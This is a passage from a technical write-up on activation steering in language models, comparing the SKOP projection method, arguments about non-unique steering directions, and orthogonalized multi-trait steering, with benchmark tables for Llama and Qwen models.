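1. Run the model on a sample of math, reasoning and instruction-following tasks, and find the tokens that receive 80% of each head's attention.
2. Subtract the keys of the remaining tokens from the keys of these important ones, and find the main directions of the differences.
3. Project enough of these directions out of the steering vector to cover 90% of the differences' total squared length.
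4. Do this only in the 20% of heads where steering would most disturb the scores.

The table compares SKOP with ordinary query steering on Llama 3.1 8B. TruthfulQA measures the intended effect of steering toward truthfulness. The other rows give capability scores, averaged over steering toward truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility.

| Test | No steering | Query steering | SKOP |
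|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

Average capability fell by 33 points with ordinary steering but only 4 with SKOP, with almost no loss of truthfulness. SKOP also helped with long prompts. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 97.8% without steering. Steering it to put its answer in quotation marks lowered accuracy to 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

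These losses are unusually large because the researchers chose the strength that worked best for each intended behavior, without limiting the damage. SKOP still lost 8.6 points on GSM8K, but the results are strong evidence that projection can work well when the directions are chosen according to how the model uses them. Extending it to the residual stream would be harder, since a vector added there changes queries, keys, values and the inputs to other parts of the model at once.

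### Why there may be no unique clean direction

If perpendicular vectors can have similar effects, a model's behavior can't reveal which of them is the real direction for that behavior. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, express this with the Jacobian J(x), a matrix that describes how every output score responds to a small change in the activation on prompt x. To first order, steering changes the outputs by αJ(x)v. If J(x)n = 0, then

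J(x)(v + n) = J(x)v,

so v and v + n have the same effect. The inert part n can be much longer than v. If v and two inert directions n₁ and n₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, then v + 3n₁ and v + 3n₂ have a cosine of only 0.1, yet their first-order effects are identical.

This is simple algebra for one prompt, but a steering vector has to work on many prompts, and n would have to be inert on all of them. An exactly inert direction may not exist even for one prompt, because a model has far more output tokens than residual stream dimensions.

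Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the inert subspace is large because activations vary mainly along 57–63 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116–139 in Qwen2.5 3B. But they used 200 prompts, with one activation vector per prompt, so they could not have found more than 200. The outputs may also be sensitive to directions along which the activations normally vary little. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the low-variance subspace matches the inert one.

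They then added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Classifiers found little difference in the traits of the resulting text, with an average Cohen's d of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the output scores (logits) 54–105% as much as the steering vector itself had.

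Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. The first change was 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the second. Most of this difference would arise even if every direction affected the outputs equally, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one. The expected ratio would then be about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were somewhat lower, so its outputs may be less sensitive to the added directions.

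The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that many different vectors can have similar effects on a particular trait while changing other outputs. For cleaning a steering vector, these other changes matter more than whether the vectors are exactly equivalent, because a component that seems to have no effect on formality could still make the model worse at arithmetic.

It also means that the behavior-specific component isn't unique. Suppose a researcher wants a certain first-order effect on one behavior and none on 67 others, averaged over a set of prompts. That imposes 68 linear conditions on a vector with 4,096 coordinates. If any vector satisfies them, a family with at least 4,028 dimensions does, and its members can differ in every effect the researcher hasn't tested. CAST's learned direction leads to one choice among many. A reasonable default would be the shortest vector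 that meets the conditions, since longer ones add parts that the tests don't require and increase the risk of second-order effects.

### When orthogonalization helps

Making steering vectors less similar has improved some attempts to steer several traits together. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained personality classifiers one after another and used their weights as steering vectors. They trained each new classifier on a mix of ordinary activations and activations already steered with the earlier vectors at random strengths, which greatly reduced the cosine similarities between the vectors.

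The researchers then tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. An AI judge scored each trait from 1 to 5.

| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

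Training in sequence produced much larger changes in all three traits with far less damage to the text, though perplexity still rose by 46%. The smaller cosines may not be the cause. The new classifiers also learned from steered activations, so they may work better because they were trained on the kind of activations they would be used on. Hoppe and colleagues warn that each trait needs weaker steering as the number of traits grows.

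In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic without making it less warm. The unsteered model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Ordinary steering against sycophancy and toward warmth reduced sycophancy to 51.5, but also reduced warmth to 30.0. Their orthogonalized methods reduced sycophancy by the same amount, but warmth fell only to 42.0 or 43.0, depending on the version.

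Their method uses different coordinates instead of removing anything from the steering vectors. With steering vectors u₁ and u₂, it writes an activation as

x = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂,

where r is perpendicular to both vectors. It changes the coordinates z₁ and z₂, then reconstructs the activation. But raising z₁ by 1 adds exactly u₁, as ordinary steering would. If the code follows these formulas, the simpler version can differ from ordinary steering only in how much of each vector it adds. The other version sets the coordinates to chosen values, so the size of the push depends on the input.

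The improvement in warmth therefore probably comes from better-chosen amounts of the same two vectors. That is useful for anyone combining traits, but it isn't evidence that removing the vectors' overlap makes either one cleaner. Reducing sycophancy still left the model considerably less warm than it was without steering.
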